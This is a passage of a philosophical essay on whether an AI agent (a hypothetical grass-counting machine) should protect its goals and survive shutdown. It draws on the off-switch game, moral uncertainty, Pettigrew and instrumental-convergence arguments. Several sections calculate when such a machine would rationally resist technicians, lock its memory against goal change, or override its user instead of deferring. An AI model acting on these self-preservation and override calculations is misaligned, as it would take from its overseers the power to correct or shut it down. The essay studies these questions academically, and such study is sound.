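In *Rejecting ethical deflationism* (2006), the philosopher Jacob Ross gave a related argument about nihilism, the view that nothing matters. He said we should choose which ethical theory to act on by considering each theory's probability and its disparity, which is the difference between the value of its best option and the average value of the others. Nihilism has no disparity, since all options are equally good if nothing matters. Ross concluded that we should set it aside in practical reasoning however probable it is. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that nothing matters still has a reason to help a neighbour, because helping is better if they are wrong and no worse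 if they are right.

MacAskill replied in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) that Ross's principle conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to circular preferences. He also raised a problem for the expected-value approach. The total can be calculated if nihilism assigns every option a value of zero, but if it assigns no value at all, one term in the sum is undefined, and so is the total.

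Even if Ross was right about nihilism, his argument gives the counter little help. The view that counting grass is worthless isn't nihilism, because it leaves open that other things are worth doing. Suppose the technicians would set the counter to watering flowers, and that this is certain to be worth $w$. Pursuing the old goal is then better only if

$$p > \frac{w+h}{v+h}.$$

With $v = 10$, $h = 0$ and $w = 3$, the counter has to be more than 30 per cent confident that counting is worthwhile. The mere possibility that counting matters is a good enough reason to continue only when there is nothing better to do and continuing has no drawbacks.

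The threshold is also very low if the goal might be enormously important. With $h = 10$ and $v = 10{,}000$, a confidence of one in a thousand is enough. MacAskill and colleagues call this the problem of fanaticism. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 per cent sure that he should, but he gives 1 per cent to a view on which lying is infinitely wrong, and in the calculation that outweighs the ten lives. Ross had suggested either accepting such conclusions or giving these views no more than an infinitesimal probability. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. They point out that Doug should also give some probability to the view that letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, in which case the method can't rank his options at all. The same problem arises for factual uncertainty, such as a small chance of an infinitely good heaven. They expect the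 same solution to work for both, but they don't think anyone has found a wholly satisfactory one. Until someone does, an agent could use this reasoning to defend almost any goal.

### Surviving to find out

The counter could also stop counting, stay in existence and investigate whether counting is worthwhile. The value of investigating depends on how it might change what the counter does. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with Jonny, who sells ice cream. A stall at the beach costs him $10, and he will earn $50 from it if the day is sunny and nothing if it rains. If the chance of rain is 50 per cent, he should rent the stall. A perfect forecast would save him $10 whenever it predicted rain, which is half the time, so he should pay up to $5 for it. If he would rent the stall whatever the forecast, he should pay nothing for it.

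They apply the same method to moral questions. Suppose the counter is 40 per cent confident that counting is worthwhile, $v$ and $h$ are both 10, and a perfectly reliable investigation lowers the payoff by 1. The counter will resume counting only if the investigation finds that counting is worthwhile.

| Option | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|
| Keep the goal and pursue it | 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = **−2** |
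| Accept shutdown | **0** |
| Survive, investigate and act on the answer | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 − 1 = **3** |

The counter should therefore preserve itself but not protect its goal from change. Investigating is worth 3 only because the counter will give up counting if counting turns out to be harmful. If it first made its goal unchangeable, it would still lose value by investigating and would then count whatever it found, for a total of −3.

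Investigating isn't the best option on either view of counting. The counter should get on with counting if it is worthwhile and stop at once if it is harmful, and either way it would save the effort of investigating. An agent that acted on whichever view it found more probable would therefore never investigate. MacAskill and colleagues use a case with this structure to argue against picking one moral theory and acting on it. In their case, Susan doesn't know whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. She should choose the third, even though she is certain that it is wrong.

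Real investigations make mistakes. If the counter's investigation gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether or not counting is worthwhile, its value is

$$0.4(1-e)\times 10 - 0.6e \times 10 - 1 = 3 - 10e.$$

This falls to zero at $e = 0.3$, where the counter might as well accept shutdown. If $e$ is above 0.4, the counter shouldn't resume counting even after a favourable answer, so it has nothing to gain from asking. In realistic cases too, advice can quickly lose its value as it becomes less reliable. MacAskill and colleagues describe a foundation with $10 million that is choosing between preventing malaria and improving the lives of hens. On their figures, it should pay up to $2.3 million to learn which option the philosophical literature supports if the literature is right 90 per cent of the time, and nothing if it is right 70 per cent of the time.

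An agent that investigates its own goal may also be biased towards approving it. Suppose the counter always approves the goal when it is worthwhile, but also approves it half the time when it is harmful. The investigation is then worth 4 − 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 0, so it does not justify surviving, even though it never rejects a worthwhile goal.

The counter cannot always justify staying in existence by asking for one more study. Suppose the first study errs 10 per cent of the time and its answer is unfavourable. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, the counter's confidence falls from 40 per cent to about 7 per cent. Even a perfect second study would then be worth only about 0.7, less than the 1 given up to run it, so the counter should let the technicians shut it down.

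### Letting a human decide

The counter could instead ask its owner. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how good a certain action would be for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action's value to her is $U$, and the value of switching off is 0.

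If she knows what is good for her and chooses accordingly, she allows the action only when $U$ is not negative. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. This is never less than the value of acting at once or of switching off, because $\max(U,0)$ is always at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. Suppose that the counter cares about its owner's good, and that counting is worth 10 to her with probability 0.4 and −10 with probability 0.6. Then:

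$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] = 0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 0 = 4$$

This is the same calculation as before, except that the agent consults its owner instead of investigating, and loses nothing by asking. The counter has a reason not to disable its off switch, because the owner will use the switch only when counting is bad for her. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that a request to shut down is itself evidence that continuing may turn out badly.

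The result depends on the owner's choice being connected to the value of the action. Lightning might also switch the counter off, but it would be as likely to strike when counting was good as when it was bad, so the counter would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed. Human mistakes weaken the connection. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability $e$, deferring is worth $4 - 10e$, and the counter does better to switch itself off once $e$ is above 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

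They also considered a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as it gets better for her, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's own choice. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow her interests. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* extended the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

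A robot that exaggerates its uncertainty is less useful, so designers should not make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted, and adding uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When deference ends

A natural objection is that the agent will stop deferring once it thinks it has nothing left to learn. With $v$ and $h$ both 10, and $p$ above 0.5, deferring is worth $10(p-e)$ and acting at once is worth $10(2p-1)$. Deferring is therefore better only when

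$$e < 1-p.$$

The counter should defer only if the owner is less likely to be wrong about counting than it is. If it is 60 per cent confident, it should defer to an owner who errs up to 40 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent it should overrule one who errs more than 1 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the limiting case, that a robot certain of $U$ will defer only to a perfectly rational human. They also note that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

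The robot doesn't have to be certain for deference to fail. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses Rob, an assistant that is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that every value from −10 to 90 is equally likely, so it is 90 per cent confident that she would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40. Deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, which is only slightly better. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, deferring is worth

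$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\epsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\epsilon,$$

and booking without asking is better once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Alice might easily be wrong that often. Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

This is consistent with a theorem of I. J. Good's from 1967, which states that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. If $E$ ranges over the things an agent might learn and $f$ over its options, then

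$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[f].$$

The maximum on the left is taken after the agent learns $E$, so the theorem assumes that the agent is still free to choose at that point. An agent that defers has given up that freedom. If Alice errs 2 per cent of the time, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but only because it will book the hotel whatever she says. Neth thinks this offers little reassurance to anyone who wanted an off switch.

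Some agents wouldn't even want to listen. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts a real machine could be certain of this, because exact updating takes too much computation and a sensible machine would know that its mechanisms can fail. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) examines cases in which the human and the AI each know things the other doesn't. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information never lowered their expected payoff, but unexpectedly, it could make the AI defer less.

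Rob isn't being unreasonable when it overrules Alice, because if its confidence is justified, her refusal may well be a mistake. Neth objects that everything now depends on the probabilities Rob starts with. Designers turned to uncertain robots because they couldn't write down exactly what people want, and specifying the right initial probabilities is presumably just as hard.

### An agent that doesn't care about worth

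A more basic difficulty is that the counter, as first described, doesn't care whether counting is worthwhile. If it spent a day investigating and became certain that counting is worthless, it would still prefer a counted lawn and go back to work. It therefore shouldn't spend any time finding out, just as Jonny shouldn't pay for a forecast when he would rent the stall regardless.

The method MacAskill and colleagues defend doesn't fill this gap. They define the appropriate option as the one that a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same beliefs would prefer. The counter isn't conscientious, though it may be rational. If Raz is right about reasons, the harm to the insects gives the counter a reason to stop whether or not it cares, but it would have that reason even if it had no doubts.

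Doubt is also not just a weaker desire. MacAskill and colleagues make this point against the theory that moral judgments are desires. A person can be fairly sure that bodily pleasure is moderately valuable, and much less sure that living autonomously is extremely valuable. How sure she is and how valuable she takes something to be can vary separately, and the strength of a desire can represent only one of them.

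An agent's doubt about its goal affects what it does when it can learn more. Suppose one machine is certain that counting is worth −2, and another gives it a 40 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 60 per cent chance of being worth −10. If they can only count or stop, they behave identically, since both expect −2 from counting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is why much AI research has ignored uncertainty about goals: replacing the possible values with their average makes no difference when the agent can't learn more. If the machines can also investigate what counting is worth, the first still stops, while the second gives up some value to find out.

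The counter might have a desire about its desires, such as a wish that it didn't want to count. This wouldn't necessarily amount to doubt about counting, because an agent can have such a wish for reasons unrelated to the goal's worth. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a demon threatens to harm your family unless you desire to keep all your promises. You would then strongly want that desire, even if you weren't at all sure that you had reason to keep them all.

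So doubt can matter to the counter only if worth is part of what it values. Its engineers could give it the final goal of doing whatever is worthwhile, with counting as its current best guess. It would then have a use for the investigation. But counting would no longer be its final goal, and the usual argument for goal preservation would apply to the new goal. Like the realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues describe, the counter would resist technicians who wanted to make it indifferent to what is worthwhile. Similarly, the robot in the off-switch game is unsure what is good for the human but certain that it should pursue her good, and nothing in the game could lead it to question that.

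Alternatively, the counter could want the lawn counted for no further reason, but only if counting is worthwhile, much as someone might want cake tomorrow only if they still feel like eating it. Counting would remain a final goal, but the counter would still lose interest in it on learning that it was worthless.

### Doubting a life's work

People often seem to want to finish a project only if it is worth finishing. A historian who has spent fifteen years on a six-volume life of a minor bishop might begin to suspect that it isn't. She probably started because she thought the book worth writing, so her suspicion bears on what she wants. It would be strange for her to reply that she cares about the book but not about whether it is any good. She has a reason to set the manuscript aside for a while, reread it, and ask people whose judgment she trusts.

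How long an agent should spend studying ethics depends on what else she could do with the time. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who can become a lawyer and improve the lives of twenty-two relatives, or work for an aid organisation and save a hundred strangers. She is 95 per cent confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5 per cent confident that they matter equally. On their figures, law has an expected value of 660 and aid work 595, so she should choose law. But if she learned that strangers matter equally, switching to aid work would do 9,340 more good, and a 5 per cent chance of that is worth 467. If she had forty working years, she should be willing to spend a little over sixteen of them studying ethics to get a perfect answer. She might learn most of what she needs much sooner, and then she should stop studying.

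The historian may be a poor judge of her own book. MacAskill and colleagues mention self-serving and status quo biases among the reasons people fail to change their moral views when they should, and fifteen years of work could easily strengthen both. She therefore has good reason to ask for the opinion of someone with no stake in the bishop.

But she has friends, other interests and a life worth living whatever she concludes about the book, so she doesn't need the chance of finding out to justify staying alive. The counter has nothing else to live for. If it doubts its goal and cares about the answer, the chance of finding out may be its only reason to keep running.

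## Whether present goals have authority over later ones

An agent whose goal is to count, and that wants to find out whether counting is worthwhile, has to decide now whether to leave that goal open to change. If it decides by $V_{t_0}$, which scores the future by its current goal, it uses the goal it is questioning to judge whether to keep that goal. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents do this by definition, so their behaviour can't justify it. $V_t$, which scores each day by the goal the agent has on that day, has a different problem because it favours whichever goal is easiest to satisfy.

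### The goals one has when choosing

The usual defence of $V_{t_0}$ is that an agent can only choose on the basis of the goals it has when it chooses. When the counter decides whether to let the technicians in, it doesn't want to water flowers, so a wish to do so can't motivate its decision. If it lets them in, it must be because of something it already wants. On the present-aim theory, an agent's reasons, as well as its motivation, depend on what it wants at the time.

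An agent that gives its present goal this authority may still have reason to give the goal up. Gallow imagines an agent with two buttons whose only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing it replaces her goal with that of pressing the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right one restores her first goal. Judged by her present goal, she should press the left button, even though she will lose the goal. An agent may also want its later wishes to come true, whatever they turn out to be. A teenager who saves money without knowing what she will spend it on seems to want this, but the counter doesn't.

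The point about motives is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish the point about reasons. Someone adding up a bill can only use the beliefs she has at the time, but the correct total doesn't depend on them. The counter may likewise have to decide with today's motives, even if they have no bearing on whether its decision is right or wrong.

A follower of Hume will answer that goals cannot be correct or incorrect. But then today's goal is not correct either, and it is unclear why it should prevail over tomorrow's. The best reply is that the present goal needs no special privilege, because an agent asking which of its goals should prevail can only judge from the goals it has at the time. This reply works only if Hume was right that reasons come from desires. On Parfit's critical present-aim theory, some present desires give no reasons, so an agent's present goal might not prevail, even though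 the agent has it now.

### Reasons that do not depend on the date

According to MacIntosh's *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001), Hume's view is that what makes an act rational can vary from person to person and over time within one person. Thomas Nagel rejected this in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), arguing that reasons are timeless.

*Nagel's Internalism* describes Nagel's example of a future holiday in Italy. The holiday gives the traveller a reason to speak fluent Italian when she arrives, and therefore a reason to enrol in a beginners' class now. Suppose she has no interest in Italian today but knows she will badly want to speak it next summer. If her reasons depended on what she wants today, she would have no reason to enrol until it was too late to learn much. Nagel thought that someone who recognises only present reasons fails to see the present as just one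 time among others.

This argument works well for the traveller, because her present and later goals don't conflict, but the counter's do. If wanting the lawn counted gives the counter a reason today, and reasons are timeless, then the counter still has that reason next week, when it wants to water flowers. Likewise, next week's wish to water flowers gives it a reason today. Nagel's argument therefore removes the present goal's special authority without giving that authority to the later goal.

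It also leaves open which goals give reasons. If Raz is right that worthless goals give none, the counter never had a timeless reason to count grass. And if watering flowers is worthwhile, the counter already has a reason to do it, and so a reason to let the technicians in, even though it doesn't yet want to.

### Weighing the two goals together

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise. He came to the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change his values. He compares a person to an organisation made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self should use its own beliefs, since they already take account of the available evidence, but score outcomes by a weighted average of all the selves' utilities.

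Suppose that the counter's present goal gives a score of 10 to keeping the goal and 1 to replacing it, while the later goal gives keeping 0 and replacement 10. Let $w$ be the weight on the present goal and $1-w$ the weight on the later one. In the simplest version of the calculation, both goals score both options:

$$\text{Keep} = 10w + 0(1-w) = 10w$$

$$\text{Replace} = 1w + 10(1-w) = 10 - 9w$$

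Keeping scores higher when $10w > 10 - 9w$, or when $w$ is more than $10/19$ (about 0.53). With equal weights, replacement scores higher, 5.5 to 5. Scoring by $V_{t_0}$ alone is the special case $w = 1$.

The calculation assumes that a score of 10 means the same for both goals. If a score of 10 for the later goal is worth 20 on the present goal's scale, the threshold rises to $20/29$, or about 0.69. One way to set a common scale is to give everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew rejects this rule because a man who kept imagining more horrifying tortures would raise the value he puts on a lemon ice cream. He suggests asking people to compare differences instead. Someone who has joined the police might judge that she values the job more than she used to, by as much as she once valued one outcome over another. Two judgments of this kind are enough to put both sets of values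 on one scale. People can perhaps make them, but it is less clear that the counter could, since after the change it might have no sense of how much it used to want the lawn counted.

Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on the weights. He denies that they must be equal, because a person who weighted their selves equally might feel alienated from their own decisions. He also thinks past goals may count. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing for a career in music before she lost interest and took up physics. Her earlier selves made sacrifices that helped her get her university place, so she may reasonably give their wishes some weight. By the same reasoning, a machine that now waters flowers might finish the count for the sake of its former self, though this would be strange if the count had never been worth making.

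### A later goal that may never exist

It seems odd to use the later goal to judge whether to keep the present one. If the counting agent refuses the change, it will never want to water flowers, so nobody will be disappointed that it went on counting.

Pettigrew's own rule avoids this, because only the selves that exist in an outcome help to score it. If the counter keeps its goal, its present and later selves both want the lawn counted. If it accepts the change, its present self scores the result at 1 and its later self at 10:

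$$\text{Keep} = 10w + 10(1-w) = 10$$

$$\text{Replace} = 1w + 10(1-w) = 10 - 9w$$

Keeping the present goal now wins whenever that goal has any weight. Replacing it could win only if fulfilling the later goal scored above 10 by that goal's own standard, or above 19 if the two goals had equal weight.

Such cases may be common among people. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, is choosing between becoming a police officer, which she currently values at 3, and becoming a conservation officer, which she values at 5. In conservation her values would stay the same, but in the police she would come to value conformity more and would value her job at 10. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present values weight $w$ and her future values weight $1-w$, joining the police is worth $3w + 10(1-w)$ and conservation is worth 5. She should join the police if $w$ is below $5/7$.

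Pettigrew's rule ignores what the later self thinks of the option not taken. This may seem perverse, but Pettigrew defends it with a choice between two menus. The first comes with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and dark chocolate ice cream even more, and the dessert is lemon sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes you hate both, chocolate slightly less, and the dessert is chocolate ice cream. Whichever menu you choose, you will prefer the chocolate to the sorbet. The first is still plainly better, because you will love what you get. The rule is convincing here because desserts are a matter of taste, so nobody needs to ask whether loving lemon sorbet is a mistake.

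The simpler calculation, with its threshold of $10/19$, is right when the agent's values will change whatever it does. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign up now to give 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities. He expects that by the time he retires he will want his children to have the money, whether or not he signs, so his present and later selves both exist whichever he chooses.

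### The Russian nobleman

Parfit describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he loses them and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

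Ordinarily, the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit compares the Russian to a general who orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to disregard any later order, and then orders a retreat. The troops should retreat. There are exceptions when a person's judgment is clouded, as when an addict begs for the cigarettes he asked you to keep from him, but the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that the wife may still regard herself as bound, because she made her promise to the young man, and her husband, who is only his later self, can't release her from it.

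Even if she is bound, the example doesn't show that the young man's goals have authority over the older man's. A promise can bind the person who made it when the person who asked for it wasn't entitled to what he wanted. And if the older man is like another person, as Parfit's way of talking suggests, the young man is giving away someone else's inheritance. Discussing a boy who takes up smoking, Parfit says that it is wrong to treat one's future self in a way that it would be wrong to treat someone else. He compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and can't defend themselves.

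The counter is in a better position than the Russian in this respect. If it locks its goal in place, it will never have a later self who wants to water flowers and can't. The Russian expects to change despite his document, which will then frustrate his later wishes.

Suppose the politics of Parfit's story were reversed. A young landowner despises the peasants, fears that age will soften him, and makes his wife promise to stop him from ever giving them land. Thirty years later he is ashamed and asks her to let him. Everything Parfit says about successive selves still applies, but it is much harder to believe that she should refuse. As with Gandhi's pill, the original story persuades us partly because the earlier goal was the better one.

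### Predicting a later self and keeping to a plan

Decision theorists have studied two strategies for agents who expect their own preferences to change. In sophisticated choice, an agent predicts what its later self will do and plans around it. In resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended, an agent adopts a plan and keeps to it even when it would otherwise prefer to do something else.

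Suppose again that the counter has ten days left, counts 1,000 blades a day, and will lose its goal tonight unless it locks its memory, which would use up three days' worth of battery. A sophisticated counter predicts that without the lock it will spend the last nine days watering flowers, whatever it intends now. It would count 7,000 blades with the lock and only 1,000 without it, so it locks its memory. Marian failed to reason this way when she didn't press her button, even though she knew she would lose interest in her blue wall.

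A fully resolute counter wouldn't need the lock. It would plan to count for ten days and keep counting until it reached 10,000, even after it had stopped wanting to. The usual argument for goal preservation assumes that an agent will pursue a goal less once it no longer has it. This is false for a fully resolute agent, so the argument gives it no reason to protect its goal.

The later counter seems to have no reason to go along with this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who wants to save for retirement but prefers one more indulgence whenever the time comes to put money aside. She wants a decent retirement throughout, so keeping to her plan serves something she still cares about. The entry sets aside agents who have changed so much that they have no lasting concerns, remarking that inconsistency over time may be inevitable for them. A machine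 is an agent of this kind if technicians have overwritten its only goal.

Resoluteness is more useful when the agent can divide its time between the two goals. The counter could leave its memory unlocked and plan to count for eight days, then water flowers for two days.

| Policy | Blades counted | Days of watering |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the goal | 7,000 | 0 |
| Leave it unlocked and do as it then pleases | 1,000 | 9 |
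| Leave it unlocked and keep to the shared plan | 8,000 | 2 |

The shared plan serves both goals better than locking does. A sophisticated counter can't choose that plan if it predicts that it will start watering on the second day. A resolute counter can, but on that day it will have to keep counting when it would rather water.

Whether this would be rational depends on a dispute that Tenenbaum (2023) describes in *Precis of rational powers in action*. On a time-slice theory, only the attitudes an agent has when it acts bear on whether its action is rational, so the later counter should break the plan. McClennen, David Gauthier, Michael Bratman and Richard Holton allow that earlier attitudes can matter too. But norms about persisting in one's own intentions, such as Bratman's and Holton's, were not designed for an agent whose goal someone else has replaced.

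Keeping to a plan is also more attractive when an agent is tempted than when it has changed its mind. Pettigrew contrasts two people who call for a priest as they are dying. Bill, a lifelong atheist, still values facing death without religion, but terror is pushing him to act against his values. Brenda was an atheist too, until Michelangelo's *Pietà* moved her to convert shortly before the accident that is killing her. Bill has reason to stick to his old resolution, but it would be odd to tell Brenda to stick to hers.

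Neither strategy depends on whether the original goal was good. A contract killer who expects to develop a conscience can be sophisticated and do the job before that happens, or be resolute and do it afterwards despite his conscience. Sophistication makes him more effective, while resoluteness makes him morally worse than he would have been if he had let himself change.

### Weights that depend on worth

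Averaging has a similar problem. Pettigrew considers someone who can either work to make an oppressive society slightly better or learn to love it as it is. Suppose her past and present selves value the oppressive society at 2 and the improved one at 6, and she gives equal weight to one past, one present and one later self. Learning to love oppression then has a value of $(2 + 2 + k)/3$, where $k$ is how much she would come to value it. If $k$ is above 14, this is more than the 6 she would get from improving society. Pettigrew calls some conclusions of this kind monstrous.

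He suggests two remedies. One is to give more weight to selves whose values are closer to the agent's present ones. This explains why Fernando should sign up for the charity scheme. The more strongly his older self would object, the further that self's values are from his present ones, and the less they count. But being close to the agent's present values doesn't show that a value is worth having. If the madman who wants a nuclear war could become gentle, this remedy would give his future self less weight the gentler he became.

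The other remedy is to give no weight to a self whose values are impermissible. This remedy does depend on the worth of the values, and if it also applies to present selves, it would stop the madman from vetoing his own reform. Pettigrew regards such limits as closer to moral requirements than rational ones. The rule also doesn't help with a goal that is merely pointless. Counting grass isn't impermissible, so the grass counter's present goal would keep its weight.

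The weights can also stand for confidence, as in the method that MacAskill and colleagues defend for moral uncertainty. Pettigrew doesn't treat changing values this way, because he finds it implausible that there is one correct set of utilities. But an agent that doubts its goal may think that one of the two goals really is more worthwhile, and $w$ could then be its confidence that the present goal is the better one.

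On this reading, the threshold is again $10/19$, even though the later goal exists only if the counter accepts it. Watering flowers could be more worthwhile than counting grass even if the counter never comes to want to water them, so that possibility counts whether the counter keeps its goal or changes it. If the scores of 10, 1, 0 and 10 now measure how worthwhile each option would be if the present or the later goal were the better one, the counter should keep its present goal only if it is more than about 53 per cent confident that this goal is better, with no extra weight for having had it first.

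## Whether protecting a goal requires protecting oneself

Suppose the counter weighs its two goals and decides to keep counting grass. It still has to decide whether to fight for its own existence. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments show at most that its survival would help it count. Whether it is rational to try to survive also depends on what the counter would have to give up in the attempt, how likely the attempt is to work, and what else the counter could do.

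### The price of resisting

If the counter doesn't resist, it will count 1,000 more blades before the technicians scrap it. If it resists and succeeds, it will count 10,000. Resistance works half the time, and if it fails, the counter still gets its 1,000. Before any costs, resisting is worth

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 + 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 5{,}500.$$

Suppose that to get away, the counter would have to abandon a memory card holding part of its earlier count. If the card records 3,000 blades, resisting is worth 2,500, which is better than 1,000. If it records 5,000, resisting is worth only 500, and the counter should let the technicians come. With a probability of success $q$ and a cost $c$, resisting is better when

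$$q \times (10{,}000 - 1{,}000) > c,$$

so at even odds the most the counter should pay is 4,500 blades. Surviving would gain it 9,000 blades whichever card it had to abandon, but only with the smaller card is it rational to fight. If the owners would respond to a failed attempt by scrapping the counter at once, leaving it with no further blades, the limit drops to 4,000.

Gallow makes the same point about money. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would probably fail and he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the two claims Goal Realization, that certain things would make many goals more likely to succeed, and Goal Pursuit, that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization,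 but Thorstad argues that Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish.

People sometimes reply that a superintelligent machine would have to sacrifice little to survive. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so we can't know how much a machine would sacrifice without knowing its desires. This answer is only partly right. Getting away would use time and energy that the counter could have spent counting, and a more capable machine would need less of both. But if a machine had an aversion to deceiving people, greater intelligence wouldn't reduce it.

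### Goals picked at random

Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent, whom he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her goals. He represents her desires by a function $D$, which gives each possible world a number for how well it satisfies her. A world is a complete way things might turn out, including what Sia does. He treats these numbers as random, under three conditions. The expected number is the same for every world. Each world's number is as likely to exceed that expected value by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Learning how much she likes some worlds doesn't change the probabilities for how much she likes the others.

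Under these conditions, Gallow's Proposition 3 states that in any one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer act $A$ to act $B$ as to prefer $B$ to $A$. The difference between their expected utilities is

$$Z = \sum_W \big[P_A(W) - P_B(W)\big]\,D(W),$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if she performs $A$. Measured from the average, each $D(W)$ is as likely to be positive as negative, and each varies independently of the rest, so $Z$ is as likely to be positive as negative too. If $A$ is hiding and $B$ is accepting shutdown, random desires favour each equally often.

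With three or more acts, some can be likelier than others to come out on top. For Proposition 4, Gallow adds the assumption that every $D(W)$ follows the same bell curve. The spread of an act's expected utility is then proportional to

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

which is 1 if the act has a certain outcome and 0.5 if it has four equally likely ones. Acts with a wider spread are more often the best available, and also more often the worst. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, she has about a 38 per cent chance of choosing the most predictable and a 29 per cent chance of choosing the least. This needn't favour survival. If Sia is a disruptive agent, Gallow notes, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

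According to Proposition 5, when Sia has $n$ acts to choose from, she has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of choosing any given one. So if she could hide, bargain or accept shutdown, there is at least a 25 per cent chance that her desires would favour accepting shutdown.

Other biases appear when one choice leads to another. Suppose Sia will choose between $a$ and $b$ tomorrow, but could first change her desires so that she would be sure to choose $a$. She could end up with $a$ and her old desires, $b$ and her old desires, or $a$ and her new desires. Changing is the best option only if she likes the third outcome most, which happens one time in three if all the values come from the same distribution. She is therefore biased towards keeping her desires. She is also biased towards having more choices later, for a similar reason. If she can take a prize now or wait for one of nine others, offered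 one a day, the first prize is her favourite only one time in ten.

Shutdown usually ends an agent's choices, so this bias will often favour survival. But it can also favour risking death, as Gallow shows with a game. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she lives, she faces the same choice again. In only one plan does she take the safe option at the start, while in many she plays at least once. If Sia chooses a plan and sticks to it, her random desires will probably favour playing, even though playing three times leaves her only a 58 per cent chance of surviving.

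Plans that involve more choices also tend to be less predictable, so Gallow's biases can conflict. Replying to a comment on a draft, Gallow admitted he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case under discussion.

### What the sampling contributes

Gallow's conditions exclude almost everything we would normally know about a goal. If Sia likes a world in which somebody counts 9,999 blades, we can't infer whether she would like one in which they count 10,000. We do know what the counter wants, so we can work out directly how much its survival would help. As Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out, Gallow's result depends on assuming total ignorance about the goals of AI systems. It counts against the claim that nearly any agent would try to survive, but not against the claim that the counter has a reason to.

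Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a conclusion more favourable to survival from weaker assumptions. Tarsney assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything, so a random agent needn't value different outcomes independently. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it faces a single lottery over outcomes. If a living agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, survival offers everything that destruction does and usually more. A random agent is then more likely to choose survival, and almost certain to if survival extends what it can bring about in every direction.

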